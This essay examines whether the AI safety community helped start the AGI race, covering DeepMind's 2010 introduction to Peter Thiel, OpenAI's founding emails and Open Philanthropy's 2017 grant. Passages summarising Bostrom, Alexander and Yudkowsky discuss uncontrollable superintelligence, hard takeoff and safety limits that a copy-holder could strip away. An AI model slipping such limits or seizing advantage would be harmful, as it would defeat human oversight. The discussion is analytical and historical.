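# Did the AI safety community start the AGI race? Insider criticism and the replies to it

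## What the charge says and what would make it true

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, funders and writers who organised around the risk that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Many are rationalists, members of a mostly online movement that studies how to reason better, or effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Some members say the community helped start the race among companies, and later states, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do. Others answer that the race was coming anyway, or that the community's involvement did more good than harm.

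The shortest version of the charge comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, though he may not have meant it as one. On February 3, 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, had by then spent some two decades warning that powerful AI would probably kill everyone. Altman's reasons were that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", helped the London company DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone respectable took AGI seriously, and "was critical in the decision to start openai". *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted With Panicked AI Researcher?* (2023), from the newsletter Smoking Robot, embedded the dated post later that month.

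Each of those reasons needs its own evidence. Altman can speak for his own interest in AGI, and there is some evidence that Yudkowsky interested others too. The reporter who profiled Yudkowsky for the New York Times (the piece also ran in DT Next as *DoomsdAI*) routinely meets employees of top AI companies who say that Yudkowsky's serial novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* inspired their choice of career. Some of them presumably joined to make AI safer, so the anecdote is better evidence that Yudkowsky influenced people than that he sped up AI development. His help to DeepMind is easier to check because it was a single event. In 2010 he introduced the founders to the investor Peter Thiel, who became their first major backer.

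The remark about OpenAI has the least support. DT Next and Alton's Spectator article *The end is nigh* both give the words "critical in the decision", but both credit them to Altman, so Altman is the only source for them. He did not explain how Yudkowsky influenced the decision. In December 2022, in a public exchange that Smoking Robot also reproduced, Yudkowsky had told Altman that as far as he could remember the two had never met. If his memory is right, he influenced the 2015 decision through his writing or through other people. Altman marked "more than anyone else" as opinion, and all three reasons could be true even if that claim is false. To test it, someone would have to rank Yudkowsky against the engineers who built the systems and the investors who paid for them.

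### The institutions and the companies

In 2000, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, its official mission until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". So the community's first organisation began with a plan to build such a system. MIRI later turned to research on how to keep such a system safe, and by 2024 it had made warning the public one of its priorities.

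In 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a community blog that became the rationalists' main meeting place and hosted much of the argument about the race. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism. It made AI safety a focus area in 2016 and became one of the field's largest funders.

The charge concerns three companies. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory in 2015. Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021.

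*Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* points out that executives at all three have said publicly that AI could lead to human extinction. Few industries talk about their product this way. These statements make the charge initially plausible because they show that the executives knew the community's central argument and at least partly accepted it, but they do not show that the argument motivated anyone to found a company.

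### Four routes into the race

The community could have fed the race through ideas, introductions, money, and people with their research.

Ideas are the hardest route to trace. A person who warns that AGI would be the most powerful technology in history also tells ambitious listeners that AGI is possible and that a great deal depends on who builds it. Some listeners will conclude that nobody should build it, and others that they should build it themselves. *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) describes Yudkowsky's influence on a DeepMind co-founder and on Thiel's early AI investments. It also notes that Yudkowsky originally wanted to hasten the "singularity", the point at which AI would surpass human intelligence.

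Yudkowsky was not the only person spreading such ideas. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who was much better known, had published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999. In *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, one of the speakers asks Metz, a New York Times reporter, why Yudkowsky's work had these effects when Kurzweil's did not catch on in the same way, even though Kurzweil's better fits the picture of AI belief as a religion. If Kurzweil's books would have drawn the same founders into AGI a little later, the community's ideas mattered less than Altman supposed. Otherwise, Yudkowsky added something that the general excitement about the future lacked.

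Making an introduction takes almost no effort, but it can greatly help a start-up that few investors would meet. The meeting with Thiel is the standard example. Nobody can judge how important an introduction was until years later.

Funding is easier to measure. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. According to the Timelines Wiki chronology, it gave MIRI $3.75 million the same year. A grant can pay for work directly. It can also reassure other donors and future employees that a laboratory is responsible, but that effect does not appear in the accounts.

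Finally, members of the community went to work at the companies. According to DT Next, some young rationalists joined MIRI and others took jobs at firms such as OpenAI and Google. Many of them did alignment research, which is meant to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. This work can also be capabilities research, which makes systems more powerful or more useful. A model that follows instructions is safer in one respect and is also a better product. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly.

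### Four claims of rising strength

People who say that the community "started the race" may mean very different things. The mildest claim is that the community took part. Either the introduction to Thiel or the grant to OpenAI is enough to establish this. It can be settled from ordinary records, and hardly anyone disputes it.

A stronger claim is that the community accelerated AGI, meaning that its actions made AGI, or a step towards it, come sooner. If a step came at time T, and would have come at time T* had a given person or group not acted, the acceleration is T* − T. Historians can observe T, but they have to estimate T* because it is counterfactual.

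The effect of the introduction that led to DeepMind's first funding depends on what would have happened without it. If the founders would have found another investor six months later, to use an invented number, the introduction brought the funding forward by six months, and AGI perhaps by less, since computing power or a missing discovery might have set the pace anyway. If they would have found nobody and given up, the effect could be years. Evidence that the meeting took place fits both cases, so it is little help in judging how much the meeting sped up AGI.

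Whether the charge is against one person or the whole community also matters. Suppose two members of the community were each ready to make the same introduction. Each can truthfully say that it would have happened without him, but the community still made the difference, because it would not have happened if both had been absent. The excuse that someone else would have done it may therefore clear each person but not the community, unless that someone else would have come from outside it.

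An even stronger claim is that the result was worse on balance. Altman's post accepted that there had been acceleration, but he seems to have welcomed it. DT Next reports that he suggested Yudkowsky might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman's essay from the same month, gives his reasons for favoring an early start. He preferred AGI to come soon and then develop slowly, because he thought companies could coordinate more easily now than later and less spare computing power would have piled up to feed a sudden jump. Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to build such a system safely, so he sees every month of acceleration as a month lost. The two men could therefore agree on the whole timeline and still disagree about whether the community did harm.

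Judging the balance requires weighing timing against how many companies compete, how cautious the leading ones are, and how much safety research exists by the time it is needed. Many in the community hoped to have a positive net effect through differential progress, which means advancing alignment faster than capabilities. Altman stated something close to this when he wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress must increase. But that ratio can rise even as the absolute gap widens. If safety goes from 1 to 3 while capability goes from 10 to 20, the ratio rises from 0.10 to 0.15, but the gap grows from 9 to 17. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so people can disagree about whether the same decade of research produced any differential progress at all. Altman also called treating the two separately a "false dichotomy", because OpenAI's best safety work had come from its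 most capable models. If he is right, critics cannot assume that the same safety work would have been done without the capability work.

The strongest claim is that members of the community were at fault given what they knew. Whether that is true depends heavily on when they acted. A researcher who joined a leading laboratory after ChatGPT could already see a contest among the largest companies in the world. Someone who arranged a meeting for DeepMind in 2010, when it was a small start-up in a field that few scientists took seriously, could hardly have foreseen it. But the community's members had been arguing since the early 2000s that AGI could decide the fate of humanity, so they had less excuse than an ordinary investor for treating a new AGI company as just another business.

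A critic may accept any of these claims and reject the next. One can accept that safety researchers helped make ChatGPT possible but think another firm would have released a similar product within months. One can believe that the community brought AGI forward by years and think, as Altman seems to, that this was for the best. One can also regret the outcome but blame nobody, because the people involved acted reasonably on what they knew. The claims are ordered by how much a critic has to prove, but the later ones do not strictly depend on the earlier ones. The community could have made matters worse without bringing AGI any closer, for instance by adding a rival and so making every company less careful. Its members could also be to blame for taking a reckless gamble, even if it happened to turn out well.

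People often confuse these claims, especially when they speak of regret. The team that runs LessWrong closed its shared offices in Berkeley in 2023 partly because it had come to doubt that the community's overall effect was good. That is a judgement about the balance of harm, not a measurement of acceleration or a confession of fault.

### Why later testimony needs care

Much of the evidence about who influenced whom comes from accounts the participants gave years later, and nearly all of them gain something from their own version.

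The charge gives founders a good origin story. If Yudkowsky was critical to the start of OpenAI, then the company grew out of concern for humanity, and its severest critic shares responsibility for it. Altman's post may have been a sincere compliment or a jibe, but either way he wasn't trying to estimate what would have happened without Yudkowsky. Funders can present their early funding as foresight while a company is admired, and as a modest safety measure once opinion turns. *AGI in sight*, a LessWrong essay by people who described themselves as outside the community's "core", went through the arguments then current for moving faster, such as the idea that building AGI earlier leaves more time to study it before others build one. It warned that far more interests favour racing than slowing down.

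Critics from inside the community have interests as well. Saying "we caused this" accepts blame, but it also puts the speaker's own circle at the centre of history. A critic may also prefer a version in which somebody else made the mistake. The quotation site Quotewise, a weak source, attributes remarks to Yudkowsky in which he traces OpenAI to a conference on the risk of AI disaster and calls the company "basically the worst possible way of doing anything". He and Altman thus agree that worry about AI risk helped to produce OpenAI, but Altman counts Yudkowsky among the causes, while Yudkowsky presents himself as a dismayed onlooker.

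Even honest memory is selective. People remember the introduction that led to DeepMind because DeepMind succeeded. They have mostly forgotten the introductions that led nowhere and the other meetings where the same founders might have found their money, but we would need to know about both to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

Some testimony deserves more weight than the rest. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, defended Altman's record on safety in November 2023, days after the board had removed and then reinstated him. Achiam (2023) disclosed that he stood to gain financially from the company, invited readers to discount his views for that reason, and promised to rely mostly on what outsiders could observe. He also admitted that in 2019 he had firmly opposed commercialising the company's work. He may still be wrong, but readers know how his interests could bias him and which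 of his claims they can check.

Documents from the time are better evidence still. In July 2026 the programmer and blogger Willison posted an extract from an email Altman sent to OpenAI's board on October 1, 2022, which came to light in the lawsuit Musk v. Altman. Altman told the board that one course of action would help discourage rivals from launching models of comparable strength and would make it harder for newcomers to raise money. He wrote this privately, two months before ChatGPT, and it shows a concern with rivals that a founder might leave out of a later account. But the email was also meant to persuade the board, so it is better evidence of what Altman wanted its members to believe than of what would have happened had OpenAI chosen otherwise.

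## 2000 to 2014: DeepMind's founders, their introduction to Peter Thiel and their first investors

Of DeepMind's three founders, Shane Legg had the longest connection with the AI safety community. In 2001 Yudkowsky set up SL4, a mailing list for advanced discussion of the singularity. Its advertised topics included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity". Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, wrote to the list and later commented on LessWrong, sometimes directly beneath Yudkowsky's posts about AGI. The philosopher Émile Torres, a severe outside critic of the community, collected this evidence in a 2024 Salon article, *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*.

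They show that the two men were in contact, but Legg must already have been interested in the singularity to join a mailing list about it. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he came to expect AGI around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He then took a doctorate under Marcus Hutter, who was working on a mathematical theory of the ideal intelligent agent, and called his 2008 thesis *Machine Super Intelligence*. Hagey gives Yudkowsky more credit and writes that he inspired a DeepMind co-founder, who is almost certainly Legg. Both accounts may be right, since Legg could have come to expect AGI because of Kurzweil, who was mostly hopeful about the singularity, and to worry about it because of Yudkowsky, who came to fear it. Legg certainly shared the worry. In 2011, a year after he helped found DeepMind, he wrote on LessWrong that AGI was his "number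 1 risk for this century".

Demis Hassabis needed no persuading that AGI was worth building. He had been a chess prodigy and then a video game designer, and after his games studio failed he went to University College London to study neuroscience. The fullest history of what followed is *The Infinity Machine* (2026) by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who had unusual access to Hassabis. *Book Review*, on the blog Millicosm, retells much of it. By the end of his doctorate Hassabis had decided to build AGI. David Silver, the programmer who had worked with him at the studio, was still sore from its failure, so Hassabis turned to Legg, a researcher he had met at University College. Mustafa Suleyman, who was more interested in practical problems such as what hospital nurses needed, became the third founder.

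### The Singularity Summit

Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and Thiel started the Singularity Summit in 2006, and the Singularity Institute ran it every year until 2012. It brought together people with unfashionable ideas about AI and people with money. Forbes (2009) reported that more than 800 people attended the 2009 Summit in New York, where a weekend ticket cost $498. Thiel spoke there, and had by then given the institute more than $100,000.

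Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the Summit in San Francisco in August 2010. In *DeepMind and Google*, a later article for the magazine *1843*, Hodson describes Hassabis stalling at the podium before naming what he wanted to build, "AGI".

At the same event, Hassabis told a reporter from *The Independent* that the singularity interested him but that he was no singularitarian, and that the idea seemed to him "a bit Californian" (*Revenge of the nerds*). He thought AI was so far from dangerous that researchers would have to do much more work before they could even analyse the dangers. He wanted a laboratory where computer scientists and neuroscientists worked together, and he expected "some amazing breakthroughs by 2020".

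This interview is unusually good evidence because Hassabis gave it before DeepMind was famous and before anyone was arguing about who had started a race. It counts strongly against the idea that the AI safety community persuaded him to pursue AGI. It also suggests that he did not yet share the community's fears in 2010, though he may have played them down for newspaper readers because he was about to ask investors for money. He had little reason to invent his ambition to build AGI.

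### Who introduced whom

In Mallaby's version, as Millicosm retells it, Legg brought Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced both founders to Thiel. Torres, writing in Salon, leaves out the introduction and says Hassabis followed Thiel back to his mansion after the Summit and asked him for money there. The Independent's reporter described an opening reception hosted by the institute's president, Michael Vassar, in an apartment Thiel had lent for the evening. Several of the Summit's speakers attended. Hassabis and Legg were also speakers, so they probably had more than one way to reach Thiel that weekend, even if they used Yudkowsky's introduction.

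Hagey tells the story in *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of Altman, which WIRED excerpted. She and Mallaby agree that Yudkowsky connected DeepMind with Thiel, but she gives him a much larger role, saying he had already shaped Thiel's thinking about AI and inspired one of DeepMind's founders. Mallaby treats Yudkowsky as one in a series of connections and gives most of the credit for the investment to Luke Nosek, a partner in Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund. When the podcaster Tim Ferriss asked Mallaby about Nosek's role in June 2026, Mallaby described the whole first investment without mentioning Yudkowsky.

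Some of this difference probably arises because Hagey was writing about Altman and Mallaby about Hassabis. Altman has publicly credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind. Hassabis kept his distance from the Summit's regulars, and a *Book review* on LessWrong quotes Mallaby's judgement that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd".

The charge is weaker if Mallaby has the emphasis right, because without Yudkowsky only one introduction would have been lost, and somebody else at the Summit could have made it. If Hagey has it right, Thiel and Legg would also have been less interested in AI, and it is less clear that anyone would have been there to introduce or that Thiel would have listened. The evidence for the introduction is good, but the evidence for the deeper influence is thinner because it depends on what Thiel and Legg would have believed if they had never read or met Yudkowsky.

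### The first investors

Nosek had been an early believer in Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, and in 2010 he was looking for another founder like Musk. Hassabis was then on the West Coast trying to raise money. Most people thought his company was a mad idea at a time when AI programs could not yet recognise a cat in a photograph. According to Mallaby, Thiel was interested but kept his distance, while Nosek was fully convinced.

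The deal nearly fell through because Hassabis refused to leave London. A *Book Review* on the Substack AI Book Review says Thiel compared investing in British AI to investing in Cambodia. Nosek offered to fly over for the board meetings. Founders Fund then put about $2 million into DeepMind's first funding round, known as series A. The round valued DeepMind at $4 million, so Founders Fund got half the company. Torres says Thiel invested $1.85 million, which may be the same investment before rounding.

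Thiel also let his partners at Founders Fund back companies they believed in, even when others had doubts. Most venture firms vote, so a few doubtful partners can stop a deal. Thiel thought that voting led firms to choose unobjectionable companies, when nearly all the profit in venture capital came from a few improbable ones. A more conventional firm might well have turned Hassabis down even if it had liked him.

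Even Founders Fund became less keen as the sums rose. By series B and C, the other partners wanted to know what DeepMind's product would be. The question exasperated Hassabis, who expected AGI to transform every product. Nosek kept promising that the firm would lead the next round, but it backed out of leading series C at the last minute and only contributed. According to the LessWrong review, Thiel had given up on investing further by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer reasonably finds it bizarre that anyone thought AGI was "too mainstream" in 2012.

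Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, also invested in DeepMind at this stage. People sometimes name him alongside Thiel as one of the company's original funders, but he has publicly corrected them. He took no part in series A, but his investment fund joined series B and C and ended up with about 1% of the company. Torres dates Tallinn's first investment to 2011.

When Tallinn invested, Yudkowsky's blog posts had already convinced him that AGI could threaten human survival, and he has since called it "by far the biggest risk" of the century. He has said that he invests in AI companies to get the people who build the technology to listen to safety concerns. This is a reasonable motive, but it is hard to say what his investment achieved for safety at DeepMind. A shareholder with 1% can talk to the founders but not outvote them, and Legg, the founder most likely to listen,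 already agreed with him about the danger. His money also helped to pay for the research at a time when DeepMind's biggest backer was having doubts. Tallinn faced the same question when he invested in Anthropic a decade later.

### What Yudkowsky and MIRI said afterwards

Yudkowsky does not seem to have published any clear statement of regret about introducing DeepMind's founders to Thiel. His remarks about the founders are fairly kind, especially compared with his harsh ones about OpenAI.

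In 2021 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, wrote that MIRI's leaders had told her DeepMind would not stop dangerous research even if someone gave it good reasons to. She said they had concluded that it was reasonable for MIRI to develop the precursors of AGI itself and compete. Yudkowsky replied that he did not remember saying this about DeepMind and that it did not sound like him. He generally thought Hassabis "more clueful than many", though "not quite on the same page". He thought even better of Legg, but did not have the impression that Legg was in charge. He said he might have doubted whether Hassabis had the power to stop Google's chief executive from turning up an AGI when Hassabis thought it a bad idea.

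Taylor then recalled Nate Soares, who led MIRI with Yudkowsky, reporting that Hassabis had said he could not prevent DeepMind's researchers from publishing dangerous work even if he tried. Yudkowsky said that this could well have happened. Taylor heard the remark second-hand and wrote it down years later, so its wording is unreliable. Still, it suggests that people at MIRI had come to worry less about Hassabis's intentions than about his ability to act on them.

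In the same exchange Yudkowsky said that throughout his career he had been open about wanting to build AGI himself if he could, although this looked less hopeful in 2020 than it had in 2010. This helps explain the introduction, because in 2010 he did not object to people building AGI as long as they knew how to make it safe. Legg was also one of the few scientists in the field who took the danger seriously.

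Shortly before DeepMind began, Legg had sketched a way of doing it in an online comment. He proposed that an organisation should act as "a kind of AGI VC [venture capital] company". It would back several promising teams and drop the ones that made no progress, while developing general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team began to make serious progress, the organisation would concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible. The plan works only if somebody can recognise the moment for caution and has the authority to make a successful team change course. Yudkowsky and Soares later doubted that Hassabis could do this.

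### How long would DeepMind have waited?

In Salon, Torres argues that DeepMind owed its start to the Summit and would otherwise have begun later or perhaps never. Torres also thinks it plausible that there would be no AGI race without the people who warned about AGI. The claim about DeepMind is well supported, but the claim about the race needs much more evidence, enough to rule out every other company and founder for more than a decade.

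If Yudkowsky alone had stayed silent at the 2010 Summit, the delay would probably have been short, perhaps a few weeks or months. Hassabis was already on the West Coast trying to raise money, he was speaking at an event whose organisers knew Thiel well, and Nosek was searching for founders like Hassabis.

Removing the Summit and the institute as well makes a much bigger difference to whether DeepMind would have found funding. Hardly anyone else wanted to pay for AGI research in 2010, and DeepMind's investors had overlapping connections. Thiel had supported Yudkowsky's institute for years, Tallinn had learned about AGI from Yudkowsky's blog, and Musk, who took a small stake, was a friend of Thiel's. If Thiel had refused, the obvious people to ask next would have been in or near the same circle. The excuse that another investor would have stepped in is fairly good for Yudkowsky as an individual,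 but much weaker for the community.

Even so, the delay might not have been long. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory at the University of Toronto produced AlexNet, an image-recognition program built from a neural network, a technique that was then obscure. Its success led companies to compete for AI researchers. If Hassabis and Legg had still been looking for a backer at the end of that year, they would have found a very different market. Thiel's complaint that the field had become too mainstream is further evidence of this change. The end of 2012 was a little over two years after August 2010, so two or three years is a reasonable upper estimate for the delay, provided that the founders had stayed together and kept trying.

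That condition may be too generous. Mallaby told Ferriss that Hassabis would happily have built AGI at a university, and founded a company only because he couldn't do it there. With no investor, Hassabis might have spent those two years as an academic neuroscientist, and a large company might have hired him in 2013. DeepMind would then never have existed, though some of its work would probably have been done anyway.

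Delaying DeepMind would also not necessarily have delayed AGI. Hinton's team built AlexNet without DeepMind's help and trained it on graphics processors that DeepMind had no part in developing. The early money gave DeepMind a head start. By December 2013 it could show an audience at the field's largest conference a program that had learned to play the Atari game Breakout through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the score. If the founders had first raised money at the end of 2012, they would have had little to show by then, and Google might not have wanted to buy the company.

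### The sale to Google

DeepMind's costs soon outgrew what its investors could provide. It was hiring in a field where salaries were rising fast, and Hassabis was spending half his time in California trying to raise money, which he hated. Musk then boasted about his stake in DeepMind to Google co-founder Larry Page, which brought the company to Google's attention. Facebook offered more than Google did, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg did not see AI as more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk also made a bid. According to the LessWrong review, Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power.

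Google bought DeepMind for about $650 million in 2014, so Tallinn's 1% would have been worth about $6.5 million. Mallaby estimates that Google spent nearly $10 billion on DeepMind's research and development over the next ten years, an average of roughly 500 times the series A investment each year. The community's money was therefore irrelevant to DeepMind's progress after 2014. The early investors mattered because they kept the company alive until a buyer as rich as Google wanted it.

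On whether DeepMind could have stayed independent, the LessWrong reviewer points to OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that an independent AGI company can raise enough money, though with difficulty. But both raised their largest sums years later, when investors had far more impressive results to look at, so they are weak evidence about what Hassabis could have done in 2013.

The founders tried to keep some control by securing a degree of independence, the right to stay in London, and an oversight committee meant to ensure that Google used the technology safely and ethically. Suleyman pressed hardest for the committee. Millicosm's reviewer calls it a complete failure, noting that it no longer exists and that Google has since completely absorbed DeepMind. Tallinn and the other early investors had even less say once they had sold their shares.

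The sale also gave a team that openly aimed at AGI the backing of Google, which already had its own AI research group, Google Brain. Hassabis hoped to gather the best researchers into one secluded project, like the Manhattan Project, that could concentrate on making superhuman AI safe. He was not trying to start a race. To avoid hard feelings over the failed bid, he invited Musk to join the oversight committee. Musk hosted a tense committee meeting at SpaceX, where he heard DeepMind's plans, and in 2015 he helped found a rival lab, OpenAI.

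## 2014 to 2017: The founding of OpenAI and the $30 million grant

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which took the community's arguments to a much wider audience. He argued that a machine far more intelligent than people would be very hard to control, and that whoever had the first one might gain a permanent advantage over everyone else. If nobody can control such a machine, it hardly matters who builds it, and the sensible thing is to hold back. But readers who think it can be controlled, and who distrust whoever is likely to build it first, have a reason to compete.

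Musk recommended the book on Twitter that August and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman praised it on his blog in February 2015. A month earlier, Musk had attended a conference in Puerto Rico where the Future of Life Institute, a young non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, brought AI researchers together with people who feared what those researchers might build. Timelines Wiki lists the conference, an open letter on AI and the founding of OpenAI as signs that AI safety was becoming mainstream in 2015.

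Musk also knew DeepMind as an investor and a member of its oversight committee. According to *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a 2017 essay by the blogger Ben Hoffman, the arguments of Yudkowsky and Bostrom had persuaded Musk to worry about AI, but he thought at first that a colony on Mars might be a refuge. Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told him that the AI would simply follow people there. Hoffman took this scene from a press account. If that account is right, Hassabis helped to alarm Musk, who came to fear DeepMind.

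### What the founders wrote to each other

The lawsuit between Musk and Altman made many of the founders' emails public, and a LessWrong user gathered them in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In the earliest, dated May 25, 2015, Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

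Altman argued that the technology would be built anyway, and defenders of the community later made the same argument. He gave it as a reason to build, rather than as an excuse for something he had already done. The argument can help make itself true, because every founder who accepts it adds a competitor and gives the next founder better grounds for thinking that nobody can stop the race.

A month later Altman described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it to empower individuals. He wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement". He proposed that five people govern the technology: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, himself and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. By November he had replaced that list with a board of himself, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever. He also wanted the bylaws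 to require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. But he had advised delaying a letter that supported regulation until the project was under way.

Mallaby told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that the early talks between Musk and Altman "were all about safety", and that the two wanted to be safer than DeepMind. The emails only partly support this. Musk and Altman mention safety from the beginning, but they write far more about whom to hire, what to pay and how to look credible beside Google. They also say very little about how to make an AGI safe. When they write about safety, they mostly discuss who should own the AGI and who should have a vote.

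OpenAI's founders were intensely afraid of DeepMind. In February 2016 Musk wrote that the company was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating what he called a deep mind would probably pass 10% within two or three years. His co-founders later told him that they shared his concern that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", according to a message in the archive Tech Emails, which collects exhibits from the lawsuit. The idea that AGI would give its owner enormous power came from the AI safety community, but the founders added the suspicion of Hassabis themselves. Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom had singled him out as a would-be dictator.

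On the day of the launch, December 11, 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone OpenAI had recruited. OpenAI responded by raising the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. These salaries were still low for the field. One researcher OpenAI wanted to hire was earning $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year at Google, and Facebook had verbally offered a member of the founding team about $1.25 million.

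These figures support both sides of the argument. The bidding for researchers had begun without OpenAI, but OpenAI could join it cheaply because its recruits would take less money to work for a cause. Altman reported them as saying that DeepMind unfortunately lacked "do the right thing" on its side. A commercial rival to Google would have had to pay the market price. The cause was benefiting humanity, which is broader than preventing catastrophe, so the AI safety community does not deserve all the credit or blame. Still, the pitch would have been much weaker without the sense that a great deal depended on who built AGI.

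### An objection within a week

Six days after the launch, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2015) published *Should AI Be Open?*, which objected to OpenAI's plan to spread the technology as widely as possible. His blog, Slate Star Codex, was probably the most popular in the community. He began with the atomic bombs in a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells, in which a man could carry enough energy in a handbag to wreck half a city. He asked readers to imagine how elites in the following years might have prepared for such bombs.

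Alexander accepted that OpenAI's approach made most sense if AI improves gradually, because people will then have to worry about who controls it. In *Should AI Be Open?* he worried about a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap in ability. His example was an AI as smart as a cow on January 1 that by February 1 has proved one of the great unsolved conjectures of mathematics and started to build a ring around the sun. Nobody would have time to correct a mistake. A team that stops to make its system safe will be slower than one that doesn't, so if everyone has the same research, the most careless team is likely to build such an AI first.

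On January 2, 2016, a correspondent whose name does not appear in the published copy emailed Musk a link to the essay, told him that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world, and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder. Within an hour Sutskever had accurately summarised the argument that if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, sharing everything helps "someone unscrupulous" who has overwhelming hardware. He replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in its name meant that everyone should enjoy the benefits, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup".

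Three weeks after the launch, the founders understood the objection and privately conceded much of it, which is strong evidence that they could have foreseen the harm. They told the public less. When *Wired* asked Brockman that March whether OpenAI was giving away all its research, he proposed to answer that this was best for the world in the short term but might not be later, and he left out recruitment.

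Sutskever's reply addressed openness but not competition. A laboratory that stops publishing is still a rival, and the others still have to worry that it will finish first. Also, not everyone concerned about AI safety sided with Alexander. That August, Viktoriya Krakovna (2016), who had co-founded the institute that held the Puerto Rico conference, noted in *Clopen AI* that the community disagreed about openness, and that many people were "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create AGI in a few hands. So a founder who asked the community for advice in 2015 would have heard serious warnings, but also some sympathy for his plan.

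### Yudkowsky's verdict

Yudkowsky has said that the launch ended his hope that powerful people would deal with the problem sensibly. He told the podcast Bankless in February 2023 that Musk had attended a conference about the danger of AI disaster, almost certainly the one in Puerto Rico, and that Yudkowsky had wondered whether this was the moment when humanity would start "acting like it cares". OpenAI came out of that conference. According to the *Full Transcript*, he called it "fairly nearly" the worst possible response, and later allowed that it might not have been literally the worst strategy. He said he did his "crying late at night" in 2015.

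Yudkowsky's reasoning is close to Alexander's but bleaker. In Yudkowsky's view, nobody knows how to build an AI that even a secret elite could control, so the danger was never that such an elite would get it. Any technique that did work would probably depend on running the system within careful limits, which anyone with a copy could remove. Musk had compared AI to summoning a demon, and Yudkowsky said Musk's solution amounted to putting a summoning circle in every household.

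In 2021 he wrote on social media that the launch wrecked humanity's chances of survival, and that nothing else its backers had done with their lives mattered by comparison. He has not softened this view since. The website Big Think quotes him telling the journalist Ezra Klein in 2025 that he realised on the day of the launch that humanity "probably wasn't going to survive this".

Much of Yudkowsky's criticism on Bankless concerns openness, which OpenAI largely gave up as its models became more powerful. That criticism now applies better to companies that let anyone download their models, but his criticism about acceleration still applies to OpenAI. His account of Musk's motives is weaker. He said Musk chose openness so that friends would stop calling him a Luddite, but the emails contain a simpler explanation, that Musk was terrified of DeepMind. Yudkowsky also traces OpenAI to Musk and the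 conference, while in the surviving emails Altman is the first to propose the project, four months after the conference. Altman's remark that Yudkowsky was critical to the decision fits the emails slightly better, since it describes an influence on Altman rather than Musk, but no email from the period before the launch mentions Yudkowsky.

### The grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, the community's largest funder, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, paid at $10 million a year for three years (*OpenAI general support*, 2017). Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with another board member. He planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.

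OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead offered general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything, even though Open Philanthropy knew that most of OpenAI's work went into advancing the state of the art. It made the offer to gain influence, writing that the case "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership" and that the money alone would only be "likely beneficial".

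Open Philanthropy's argument for seeking influence started from the possibility that transformative AI might arrive within 20 years or sooner. If it did, the most important organisations would probably be the few that were deliberately trying to build it, did leading research and employed the best people. Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. Such an organisation could give safety researchers a useful place to work, make their subject respectable and have a say in policy. A group devoted only to reducing risk would have much less control over events. So influence inside a leading AI organisation was worth paying for, even if the chance of a very large effect was small.

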